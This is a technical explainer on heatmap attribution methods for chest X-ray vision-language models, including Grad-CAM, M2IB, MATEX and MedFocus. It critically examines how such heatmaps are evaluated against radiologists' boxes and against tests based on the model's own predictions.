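Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's can show that a model uses the X-ray, but not which part of it. Researchers usually draw a heatmap to find that part. Matching models, which score how well an image fits a text, are the simplest to start with because each heatmap is used to explain only one number.

The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. If $v$ is the vector for the X-ray and $t$ the vector for a phrase such as "right lower lobe opacity", the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

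$$S = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should. Suppose the phrase scores high on a film whose right lower lobe is clear, and an engineer wants to know which parts of the image raised the score. The version of CLIP used in most of the experiments below cuts the image into a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches, so the heatmap can't show detail finer than a seventh of the film's width. The image and text encoders work separately, so the phrase doesn't affect $v$ and matters only in the final comparison.

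### From one score to a map

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. It starts from the activations of a late layer. Write $A_{pk}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at patch $p$, with $N$ patches in all. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all positions, which gives one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels at each patch:

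$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{pk}}, \qquad H_p = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_{pk}\Big)$$

A patch is hot if it strongly activates channels that raise the score. Setting negative values to zero throws away evidence against the phrase.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, needs no gradients. CLIP's image encoder carries a summary token alongside the patches, and the final state of that token becomes $v$. Rollout takes each layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads, as a matrix $A^{(l)}$. Because a layer also passes each token's old value along, rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the layers together:

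$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The summary token's row of $R$ estimates how much of each patch reached the summary. The formula doesn't use the phrase, so rollout produces the same map for "right lower lobe opacity" as for "pneumothorax".

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf brought the phrase back in 2021 by weighting attention with gradients. In the form that Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, give for it, the method is

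$$R = \prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\big(\nabla_{A^{(l,h)}} S \odot A^{(l,h)}\big)^{+}\Big)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. A large attention weight now counts for nothing if changing it would leave the score alone.

The multimodal information bottleneck (M2IB) works differently, by disturbing the network. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, add noise to the numbers $f_i$ that one layer of the image encoder produces:

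$$z_i = \lambda_i f_i + \sigma(1-\lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\lambda_i$ is a dial between 0 and 1. At 1 the original number passes through untouched, and at 0 only noise does. For each pair of film and phrase, M2IB searches for the dial settings that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(t, g(z))\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(z \,\|\, \text{pure noise}\big)$$

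where $g$ is the rest of the image encoder. The KL term measures how far $z$ is from pure noise, and so limits how much of the film gets through. The setting $\beta$ is the price of letting it through. The search therefore keeps what the phrase needs and drowns the rest, and the dials that stay high mark the important patches. It takes about 1.2 seconds per pair.

### The bottleneck on four patches

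Take a film of four patches, each described by a single activation equal to 1. On a standard chest film the patient's right side is on the viewer's left, so the right lower lobe is in the lower left patch. Let the score for "right lower lobe opacity" be

$$S = 0.4\,z_{\text{lower left}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{upper left}}$$

with no contribution from the two patches on the right. The noise averages out to zero, so turning a patch's dial up to $\lambda$ adds its coefficient $w$ times $\lambda$ to the expected score. With $\sigma = 1$, the KL cost of one dial works out as

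$$\lambda^2 - \lambda - \ln(1-\lambda)$$

which is 0 at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.44 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The best setting is the point where a little more score is worth exactly a little more cost:

$$w = \beta\Big(2\lambda - 1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the lower left patch settles at 0.72 and the upper left at 0.16. The other two stay at 0 because opening them would add a penalty without any benefit. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 lowers the first two to 0.50 and 0.08, which makes the map fainter even though the film and the model are the same. Wang and colleagues report that M2IB is sensitive to such settings, and that a smaller $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area.

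Grad-CAM does badly on the same four patches because it gives them all the same score. The single channel's average gradient is $(0.4 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1125$, and every activation is 1, so every patch gets 0.1125. Averaging over positions does little harm when a channel responds to one pattern wherever it appears, because the activations then show where the pattern is. Channels in convolutional networks tend to behave this way, but those in transformers, such as CLIP's usual image encoder, are less certain to.

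### Overlap with radiologists' boxes

MS-CXR, which Benedikt Boecking and colleagues released in 2022, pairs chest X-rays with short phrases describing a finding and boxes that radiologists drew around it. The dataset has become a standard localisation test. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model that drafts radiology reports, still uses it to check heatmaps.

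Wang and colleagues ran it on a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. They marked the pixels above a 75% threshold and measured their overlap with the boxes as intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. They also used three tests that need no radiologist. The first two multiply the X-ray by its heatmap, which darkens the areas with low heatmap values, and recompute the score. One records how far the score drops on average, and the other records how often it rises. The third, ROAR+, blanks out the pixels with the highest heatmap values, fine-tunes the model on the altered X-rays and measures how much worse it does. The table gives their image results, with those of a newer method, MATEX, in the bottom row.

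| Method | Overlap with boxes (IoU, %) | Score drop (%, lower is better) | Pairs whose score rose (%) | ROAR+ (%, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.56 | 2.76 | 12.64 | 3.54 |
| Plain pixel gradient | 21.60 | 0.81 | 35.08 | 25.46 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 21.65 | 1.87 | 21.44 | 24.42 |
| M2IB | 22.59 | 0.55 | 45.92 | 38.7 |
| MATEX | none given | 0.51 | 47.55 | 37.9 |

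M2IB's overlap with the boxes is one percentage point higher than that of the plain gradient, the oldest and simplest method in the table. All the overlaps are low, possibly in part because of how the test works. If the threshold keeps the hottest quarter of the film and the box covers a tenth of the film, even an ideal map would reach only 40% overlap, and a quarter chosen at random would reach about 8%. Wang and colleagues add that M2IB outlines shapes while the boxes are rectangles, and that the model may have learned only a coarse link between X-rays and notes.

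M2IB leads by more on the other tests, but two of them favour it because they measure whether the score stays high under the mask, and M2IB searches for a mask that keeps the score high. ROAR+ is less circular, although Wang and colleagues also recommend using it to choose M2IB's settings.

### Adding anatomy from the phrase

MATEX tries to improve the map with knowledge of the chest. Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), in *MATEX*, begin with a gradient map $G$ and combine it with three other ingredients:

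$$A_{\text{MATEX}} = 0.5\,G + 0.2\,F + \lambda_c\,(C \odot G) + 0.2\,(M \odot G)$$

$F$ is a variant of rollout. It adds up the summary token's attention to each patch across the layers, giving deeper layers more weight, whereas Abnar and Zuidema multiplied the layers together.

$C$ is higher for patches that get similar attention in every layer. For patch $p$, $C_p = 1/(1+\sigma_p)$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of that attention across layers. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so $\sigma_p$ cannot exceed 0.5 and $C_p$ cannot fall below 2/3. Because 49 patches share the attention, $C_p$ will usually be close to 1. Unless the software rescales the weights first, this filter should change the map very little.

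A parser builds $M$ from the text. It finds phrases that name a location, such as "left base", and turns each into a rectangle on the X-ray. $M$ rises from 1 at the rectangle's edge to a peak of $\lambda_s$ in its middle. Imran and colleagues tuned $\lambda_s$ between 1.5 and 3.5. With $\lambda_s = 3.5$, $\lambda_c = 0.4$ and $C$ near 1, MATEX multiplies the gradient by about 1.6 in the middle of the named region and by 1.1 elsewhere.

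The rectangles may be on the wrong side. The paper places "right apex" where $x$ runs from 0.5 to 1, and "left base" in the other half of the image. If $x$ runs from left to right, as it normally does, the "right apex" rectangle is on the viewer's right, which is the patient's left, and the method would brighten the wrong lung. A box-overlap score would probably reveal this. Imran and colleagues list localisation accuracy among their measures but don't report it in their result tables, and they support their claim of sharper localisation than M2IB with five example films.

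MATEX's reported scores are close to M2IB's. MATEX is slightly ahead on the two masking tests and slightly behind on ROAR+. Its lead is larger when the researchers mask words instead of pixels. In that test, the score rose for 50.07% of pairs, against 35.48% with M2IB. The rows for the older methods match Wang and colleagues' table digit for digit, so they were most likely copied from it. But Wang and colleagues tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on chest X-rays, while Imran and colleagues describe theirs only as pretrained CLIP. If the models differ, they could account for some of the difference in scores between methods.

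The word-based term also makes it harder to find out why a model failed. Imran and colleagues give the example of a report that mentions the left lower lung while the raw map highlights the mediastinum, the middle of the chest. Their method shifts the heat towards the lung, which makes the map look better but weakens the one visible sign that the model used the wrong region.

### Heat for findings that are not there

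M2IB looks for the part of the image that best supports the text, so it assumes that the text fits the image. That assumption is false when a model has matched an X-ray to the wrong phrase. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, argue that M2IB therefore forces an explanation onto mismatched pairs. On everyday photographs with outlined objects, M2IB's overlap with the outlines was 14.20% for accurate captions and 8.73% for captions they had deliberately altered. Their version estimates how unreliable each pair is and fits unreliable pairs less strongly, which raised the two figures to 16.26% and 11.83%.

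In a related fault, many methods highlight the dog when asked for a map of "cat" on a photograph of a dog. Bilgiç and colleagues trace this to the text vectors. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of the 1,000 category names in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The mean was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.097, so no two names had unrelated vectors.

The consequence takes one line of algebra. Let $a$ be the text vector for a finding that is on the film, say "effusion", and $b$ the vector for one that isn't, say "atelectasis" (a collapsed part of the lung). Both have length 1, and suppose their cosine is 0.6. Then $b$ splits into a part along $a$ and a part at right angles to it, and if the map depends linearly on the text vector, it splits in the same way:

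$$b = 0.6\,a + b_{\perp}, \qquad H_b = 0.6\,H_a + H_{b_\perp}$$

The map for atelectasis contains a copy of the map for effusion at 60% strength. Bilgiç and colleagues call this copy a ghost signal. Methods that set negative values to zero, such as Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention, are only approximately linear, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

The remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes what the text vector shares with a list of distractors before computing the map. It finds the distractor most aligned with the query, subtracts the shared part from the query, and repeats with what remains. With effusion as the only distractor, the resulting vector is $r = (b - 0.6a)/0.8$, which is at right angles to $a$, so the ghost disappears. In the main experiments, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the list of 15 look-alikes, 15 things that often appear in the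 same scene and 10 broader or narrower terms.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and heatmap method on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects. Cleaning the maps raised the average score for separating present from absent objects from 70.65 to 75.52, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Nearly all of the gain came from better maps of present objects, whose overlap with the outline rose from 48.20% to 51.61%. For absent objects, the overlap was 40.12% before cleaning and 40.27% after, so the average map still covered the wrong thing about as much as before. In a study with 200 participants, people were better at telling which object a map belonged to when it had been cleaned.

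All of this work used ordinary photographs. In radiology, the list of distractors would need more care because many terms are subtypes of others. Consolidation is one kind of opacity, so removing it from the heatmap for "opacity" could delete real evidence along with the false signal. Bilgiç and colleagues drop distractors that are too similar to the query, which helps only if the similarity cut-off is well chosen.

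The uncleaned map is also worth keeping, because the model's own score for "atelectasis" contains the same 60% share of its score for "effusion". If the film shows fluid and the model wrongly matches it to "atelectasis" because of that overlap, a map that highlights the fluid correctly explains the error. The cleaned map explains the score of a vector that the model did not use. An engineer looking for the cause can draw both maps and see where they differ.

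### Whose reasons a box records

Researchers had compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings before most of these methods reached matching models. In October 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published a benchmark of seven heatmap methods in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The models were classifiers, which take no text and output a probability for each of ten findings. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others outlined them to set a human standard. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the first group's outlines was 24% worse than the second group's. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The researchers concluded that the maps might not be ready for clinical use, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that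 compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap four years later. The hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer. Radiologists who marked one point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

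Such figures measure plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats a heatmap's plausibility as its match with the area that a radiologist identifies as relevant, scored by IoU among other measures. The radiologist draws the box from the film, without any knowledge of the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues more generally that measures of this kind compare an explanation with knowledge that is independent of the model, so they can unfairly penalize an accurate explanation of a model that works in its own way.

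On a film that shows both a drain and an effusion, a model that uses the drain shortcut gives the right answer, but it scores "pleural effusion" high because of the drain. A faithful map highlights the drain, while the radiologist's box surrounds the fluid, so the overlap may be close to zero. A good method should get that low score on this model. A map that shaded both lung bases for every question about effusion, without using the model, would score much higher. Wang and colleagues accept that even a perfect map can score badly when the model is poor, so they added tests that don't rely on boxes.

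They also checked whether M2IB's maps depend on the model by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps changed, as they should. Imran and colleagues do not report this check for MATEX. It would be especially useful there because the word-based term favours the named region regardless of the weights.

On real X-rays, heatmaps that look good can score poorly on tests based on the model's predictions. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed chest X-rays bit by bit, hottest parts first, and tracked a classifier's prediction. Grad-CAM and XRAI, which the researchers judged to produce more focused maps, scored 0.594 and 0.610, while revealing the X-ray in a random pattern scored 0.683. The researchers concluded that the test should be used with caution, though it is equally possible that the attractive maps were wrong about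 the model. In models that generate text, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found in *Attention Without Grounding* that heatmaps did not track the regions that changed the answer.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its map looks plausible. Using 303,768 decisions per model from three hospital collections, they compared how strongly each map concentrated on the chest with the model's confidence, meaning the distance between its score and the cut-off for calling a finding. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the calls cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the American hospital where the network had trained, choosing by map slightly raised the share of wrong calls, from 63.6% to 64.8%.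 Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector built at that hospital improved its score by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Part of the reason is that a network of this type averages its last layer over the X-ray just before it computes its score. The unclipped heatmap is therefore the same score spread out over the patches, and it cannot provide an independent check on that score. The measure of plausibility was also coarse. A map that highlighted a chest drain would have counted as well placed, because the drain lies inside the chest.

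## Eleven attribution methods tested on chest X-ray questions

A model that generates text, unlike a matching model, has no single score to explain with a heatmap. If it writes "Yes, there is fluid at the left base", every token has its own probability. The probability of "fluid" may depend on a white area on the film, while the probability of "base" may depend mainly on the preceding words, "fluid at the left". A researcher has to choose which of these probabilities to explain before drawing a heatmap.

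Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, had to make this choice for RetinaVLM, a model that writes reports on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Its patients have age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The researchers wanted to know which part of a scan lay behind a passage such as "large subretinal fluid". They tried the attention weights of the language model, Llama 3, and got no meaningful maps. They then applied Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method from the previous section, to the sum of the tokens in the passage:

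$$S_P = \sum_{t \in P} s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's score for the token it generated at position $t$ of passage $P$. Summing these scores gives one number for the passage, which Grad-CAM can treat like a classifier's output. The sum gives filler words the same weight as "fluid", so a long passage can blur the map.

RetinaVLM's maps are coarse because the model receives a scan as a six-by-six grid of visual tokens. At the scanner's resolution, each cell covers about 220 by 750 micrometres, while some signs of the disease are as small as 30 micrometres. Holland and colleagues judged the maps by eye and found that they highlighted relevant areas, including fluid. But RetinaVLM sometimes reported fluid that was not there, and Grad-CAM produces a map whether or not the passage is true. Testing whether such maps show what a model used requires knowing the right answer in advance.

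In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to create such cases and ran eleven attribution methods on them. Three of the methods, attention rollout, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention, appeared in the previous section. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and the "attention head" method shows the weights of the single head that did best on a small tuning set. The other six need some explanation.

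### Gradients along a path, relevance, hidden patches and pointing

A plain gradient can be close to zero when the evidence is overwhelming. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan designed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, fades in the real image $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

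Suppose the score rises from 0 to 2 as one white area goes from brightness 0 to 0.5, then stays flat up to the area's real brightness of 1. The gradient is 0 at the real image, but along the path it is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 2, so the area gets a value of 2, its full effect on the score. In general, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

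The choice of baseline matters a lot on an X-ray because any pixel equal to the baseline gets zero attribution ($x_i - x'_i = 0$). With a black baseline, the black parts of a film can never be highlighted, even though a collapsed lung shows as a dark area. Xiong and colleagues tried a zero image and an image of average brightness for each model, kept the better one, and approximated the integral with 36 steps.

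Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the output and hands the score back through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron $i$ sends the amount $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, it receives a proportional share of that neuron's relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 0.75 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This rule suits simple layers, but attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and researchers have proposed different ways of splitting the credit between them. Xiong and colleagues used a version that passes relevance back through the attention weights.

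Occlusion maps, from Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014), need no access to the inside of the model. The software covers one patch $p$ at a time and records how far the score falls:

$$E_p = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus p})$$

RISE, by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko (2018), hides many patches at once. It runs the model on $N$ randomly masked copies of the image, and the value of a patch is the average score over the copies in which that patch was visible. With a mask $M_n$ that is 1 for visible patches and 0 for hidden ones, and half the patches hidden each time,

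$$H_p = \frac{1}{0.5\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(p)$$

Occlusion and RISE give different results when the evidence is in two places. Suppose a film shows fluid at both lung bases, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.9 if at least one base is visible and 0.2 if neither is. Covering either base alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion gives each base a value of 0. RISE hides both bases in about a quarter of its copies and scores each patch by the average probability over the copies where that patch is visible. The average is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725$ for a patch that doesn't matter and 0.9 for either base, so both bases score higher. Xiong and colleagues used only 64 random copies per film, which leaves a lot of noise in each average.

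The last approach is to ask the model where the evidence for its answer is. In one version, the researchers asked for the coordinates of a box around the evidence. In the other, they asked for the names of the relevant regions and passed these to MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images. But a model that has learned where effusions usually appear can give the right location even if it barely used the X-ray to answer.

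### A benchmark made by editing films

Xiong and colleagues also compared heatmaps with radiologists' boxes, but they added tests to check that each box mattered to the model in question.

The researchers started with 6,170 questions from three public collections of chest X-rays with marked findings: 1,405 from ImaGenome, 2,108 from VinDR-CXR and 2,657 from PadChest-GR. Every question has the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and the right answer is always yes because they kept only marked abnormalities. They put the questions to six open models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families.

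A question had to pass three filters, separately for each model. For a film with an effusion, the model first had to answer "Yes". Second, its answer had to change to "No" after RadEdit, a generative image editor for X-rays, repainted the area inside the radiologist's boxes with the instruction "No effusion". Third, its answer had to stay "Yes" both times RadEdit repainted everything outside the boxes, once with the same instruction and once with "No abnormality". The third filter excludes questions where the model would change its answer after any edit.

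The second filter matters because a model that always answers "Yes" passes the first one every time. Gemma3-4B got 84.7% of the ImaGenome questions right when it had to answer directly, but only 3.0% of the questions passed all three filters. MedGemma-4B got 57.9% right, and 19.9% passed all three.

The researchers ran everything in two modes. In the direct mode, the model answers yes or no immediately, and in the reasoning mode it thinks step by step first. The 3,940 surviving cases make up MedGround-Bench, with 1,880 from the direct mode and 2,060 from the reasoning mode. In each mode, about 5% of the 37,020 combinations of question and model survived.

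The rejected correct answers were not all lucky guesses. A model may have found legitimate evidence outside the box, as the radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study evidently did. Xiong and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which doctors identify by comparing its width with the chest's. The editor may also have failed to remove a finding completely.

### Most maps did no better than shading the whole film

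To compare a map with the radiologists' boxes, the software kept the highest-valued tenth of the map's non-zero pixels, grouped neighbouring ones, and drew a rectangle around each group. Besides IoU, the researchers measured precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the boxes, and recall, the share of the boxes that the highlighted area covers. The table gives the results for direct answers, in percent. Its last row is a twelfth method, MedFocus, which Xiong and colleagues developed themselves.

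| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDR-CXR | IoU, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 15.87 | 6.93 | 14.33 | 48.17 | 19.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 | 12.70 | 3.30 |
| LRP | 5.67 | 1.93 | 4.12 | 22.61 | 6.84 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 | 39.25 | 99.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 8.53 | 20.33 | 44.81 | 80.62 |
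| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 7.40 | 18.28 | 44.40 | 65.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 | 46.39 | 13.45 |
| Asking for coordinates | 8.24 | 2.45 | 7.55 | 15.24 | 17.73 |
| Asking for names, then MedSAM | 37.62 | 8.33 | 21.76 | 46.62 | 74.64 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 | 60.25 | 36.72 |
| RISE | 19.17 | 10.14 | 16.80 | 50.35 | 24.18 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 | 64.65 | 80.06 |

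Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the eleven existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but a rectangle around the entire film would produce the same pattern of scores. The method's recall is 99.90% on ImaGenome and 100% on VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR, and its precision is practically the same as its IoU. The rectangle's precision would equal the share of the film that the boxes cover, so that share would be about 39% on ImaGenome, 8% on VinDR-CXR and 23% on PadChest-GR.

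These shares are the precision that a randomly placed area would have, about 39% on an ImaGenome film. Attention rollout, LRP and the models' own coordinates all scored well below that, so they tended to highlight areas away from the finding. Occlusion, at 60%, found part of the evidence but covered little more than a third of the boxes.

The fixed cut-off disadvantages some methods, since a map that keeps a tenth of its pixels cannot fill boxes that cover 39% of the film. Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the cut-off for three methods, separately for each model, on 144 other questions. Averaged over all the direct cases, IoU rose from 14.01% to 25.29% for the attention head, from 13.24% to 26.40% for integrated gradients and from 20.41% to 25.84% for occlusion. Nearly all of the gain came from highlighting more of the film. For integrated gradients, recall rose from 21.62% to 75.53%,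 while precision fell from 37.14% to 34.54%.

A rectangle around the whole film would score about 26.3% by the same average, so tuning raised three quite different methods to about the score of a map with no information. Their maps do contain some information, because their precision is higher than the whole film's, but higher precision barely raises IoU on boxes this large.

Results also depend heavily on the model. When Xiong and colleagues repeated the test on Lingshu-7B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Grad-CAM's IoU on ImaGenome was 8.87%, about a quarter of its score in the main test. The averages count every case equally, and the two MedGemma models supplied 55% of the direct cases.

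In the reasoning mode, the methods had to explain the probability of the whole generated sequence, much as Holland and colleagues explained a whole passage. Many methods did worse in this mode. For example, Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.54% to 23.70% on ImaGenome.

### Blacking out one organ at a time

MedFocus replaces the free-form heatmap with a choice among named parts of the chest. Its eleven regions include each lung, the outline of the heart, and the two costophrenic angles (the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid collects first). It also tries four pairs of regions, such as both lungs together.

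It first has to find these regions on the patient's film. For that, it starts from a normal X-ray on which the regions are already marked and uses a technique called optimal transport. Think of the brightness of each film as a heap of sand. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the sand of the normal film into the shape of the patient's film, where the cost $C_{ij}$ of moving a grain from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ is the squared distance between them. An effusion adds white, so the two heaps don't weigh the same. The unbalanced version allows for this by charging a penalty for sand that appears or disappears:

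$$T^* = \arg\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}T_{ij} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(T\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(T^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{tgt}})$$

$T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{tgt}}$ are the brightness patterns of the two films, and the KL terms grow as the plan departs from those patterns. The area that receives brightness from the normal film's left lung is taken as the patient's left lung. MedSAM then cleans up the outline.

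Next, MedFocus blacks out the rectangle around one region $c$ and measures how much less probable the model's own output becomes. It does not let the model write a new answer. It feeds back the original tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ and adds up the drops in their log-probabilities:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde x_c)\big)$$

where $\tilde x_c$ is the film with region $c$ blacked out, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. The region with the largest $\Delta_c$ becomes the explanation.

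Suppose a patient has fluid on the left, and the model answered "Yes" with probability 0.90.

| Region blacked out | Probability of "Yes" | $\Delta_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right lung | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Heart | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Left lung | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Both lungs | 0.40 | 0.81 |

MedFocus would report "both lungs", even though the right lung hardly matters, because blacking out both scores slightly higher than blacking out the left lung alone. If the model had also written a reason, the formula would be applied to each word of it as well. Suppose blacking out the left lung halves the probabilities of "fluid" and "left" and raises that of "base". The first two words add 0.69 each, and "base" adds nothing because the formula counts only decreases. With the 0.69 from the answer itself, the left lung's total becomes 2.08.

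If the largest $\Delta_c$ is below 0.29, MedFocus treats the answer as not explained by any region and reports the whole film. This cut-off corresponds to a fall to 75% of the original probability.

On the direct cases, MedFocus reached an average IoU of 37.93%, against 26.40% for the best tuned alternative. It took 1.65 seconds per X-ray, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 7.60 for integrated gradients. In the reasoning mode, its IoU on ImaGenome was almost unchanged at 52.95%. On the other two collections, it fell from 15% and 33% to about 10% and 27%, calculated from the results Xiong and colleagues give for each model, though the two modes contain different cases.

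The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without MedSAM, the IoU fell only to 36.24%. Replacing optimal transport with regions from Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector, lowered it to 29.96%. Blacking out the exact outline of a region gave 33.76%, and having RadEdit paint healthy tissue into the rectangle gave 32.27%.

Blacking out part of an image is a crude test, so Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere as a control. Blacking out the region MedFocus had chosen lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.22 on average, while the control lowered it to 0.57. Part of that gap comes from how MedFocus chooses the region. It picks the one with the largest drop out of fifteen candidates, which will nearly always produce a larger drop than a single rectangle placed by a fixed rule.

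### What the benchmark cannot test

MedGround-Bench includes only correct model answers, because Xiong and colleagues saw no reliable way to say what the right heatmap for a wrong answer would be. If a model wrongly answers "Yes" about an effusion, for example, no radiologist can draw a box around fluid that isn't there. That kind of error could not arise in the benchmark, though, because all its questions concern findings that are present. The discarded answers were all missed findings.

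A method's score on this benchmark therefore measures how well it works when the model is right for roughly the right reason. It doesn't show whether the method can locate a drain that misled a model. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who also ran MedFocus on the discarded cases. Its regions overlapped least with the radiologists' boxes when the model was wrong, more when the model was right but the case failed a filter, and most in the benchmark itself. This is the pattern one would hope to see, but low overlap on a wrong answer could mean either that the model used the wrong region or that MedFocus failed to find the right one.

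The benchmark may also favour MedFocus, which its makers designed. The benchmark and MedFocus both work by changing a region of the image and checking the answer, so a case is included only if the model reacts to that sort of change. However, Occlusion and RISE also change regions, and they did much worse. MedFocus also did better with black rectangles than with RadEdit, the tool used to build the benchmark, whereas a method that exploited RadEdit's quirks would be expected to do better with RadEdit.

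A more serious overlap is in the vocabulary. The eleven regions and the normal films that MedFocus starts from both come from ImaGenome, which also supplied 43% of the direct cases. ImaGenome's boxes follow those same regions, so on these cases MedFocus is in effect choosing from a list that contains the right answer, and its lead is largest there. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked areas are much smaller, MedFocus scored 14.86% against 13.62% for plain occlusion, but occlusion had better precision, 22.13% against 16.00%.

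The eleven rivals to MedFocus don't include a fixed rectangle around both lungs, which could be drawn without running any model and might have scored well. MedFocus chose the left lung in 75% of the direct ImaGenome cases and the right lung in 74%, counting cases where it chose both, and 767 of the 804 cases had a marked area in the lungs.

MedFocus could also choose the costophrenic angles, but it rarely did. The radiologists' boxes included them in 205 of the 804 ImaGenome cases, while MedFocus picked the left one in 2.1% and the right one in 1.5%. Many of those boxes also covered the lung, so "left lung" was often a reasonable answer. But the rectangle around a lung normally includes its lower corner, so blacking out the lung removes nearly everything that blacking out the smaller rectangle would, and more. In the published examples, when a question was about a small nodule or a piece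 of metal, MedFocus highlighted large parts of the chest with every model.

MedFocus's vocabulary is its main weakness for investigating errors, because it has no entry for a chest drain, a pacemaker, or the letter that marks the patient's left side on the film. If a model answers "Yes" because of a drain on the left, MedFocus will most likely report "left lung", which is what a radiologist would expect if the model had found the fluid. If a mark in the corner of the film caused the answer, MedFocus may find that no region matters and report "whole film". Occlusion is noisier, but its patches also cover the corners, so it can find a cause that nobody thought to list.

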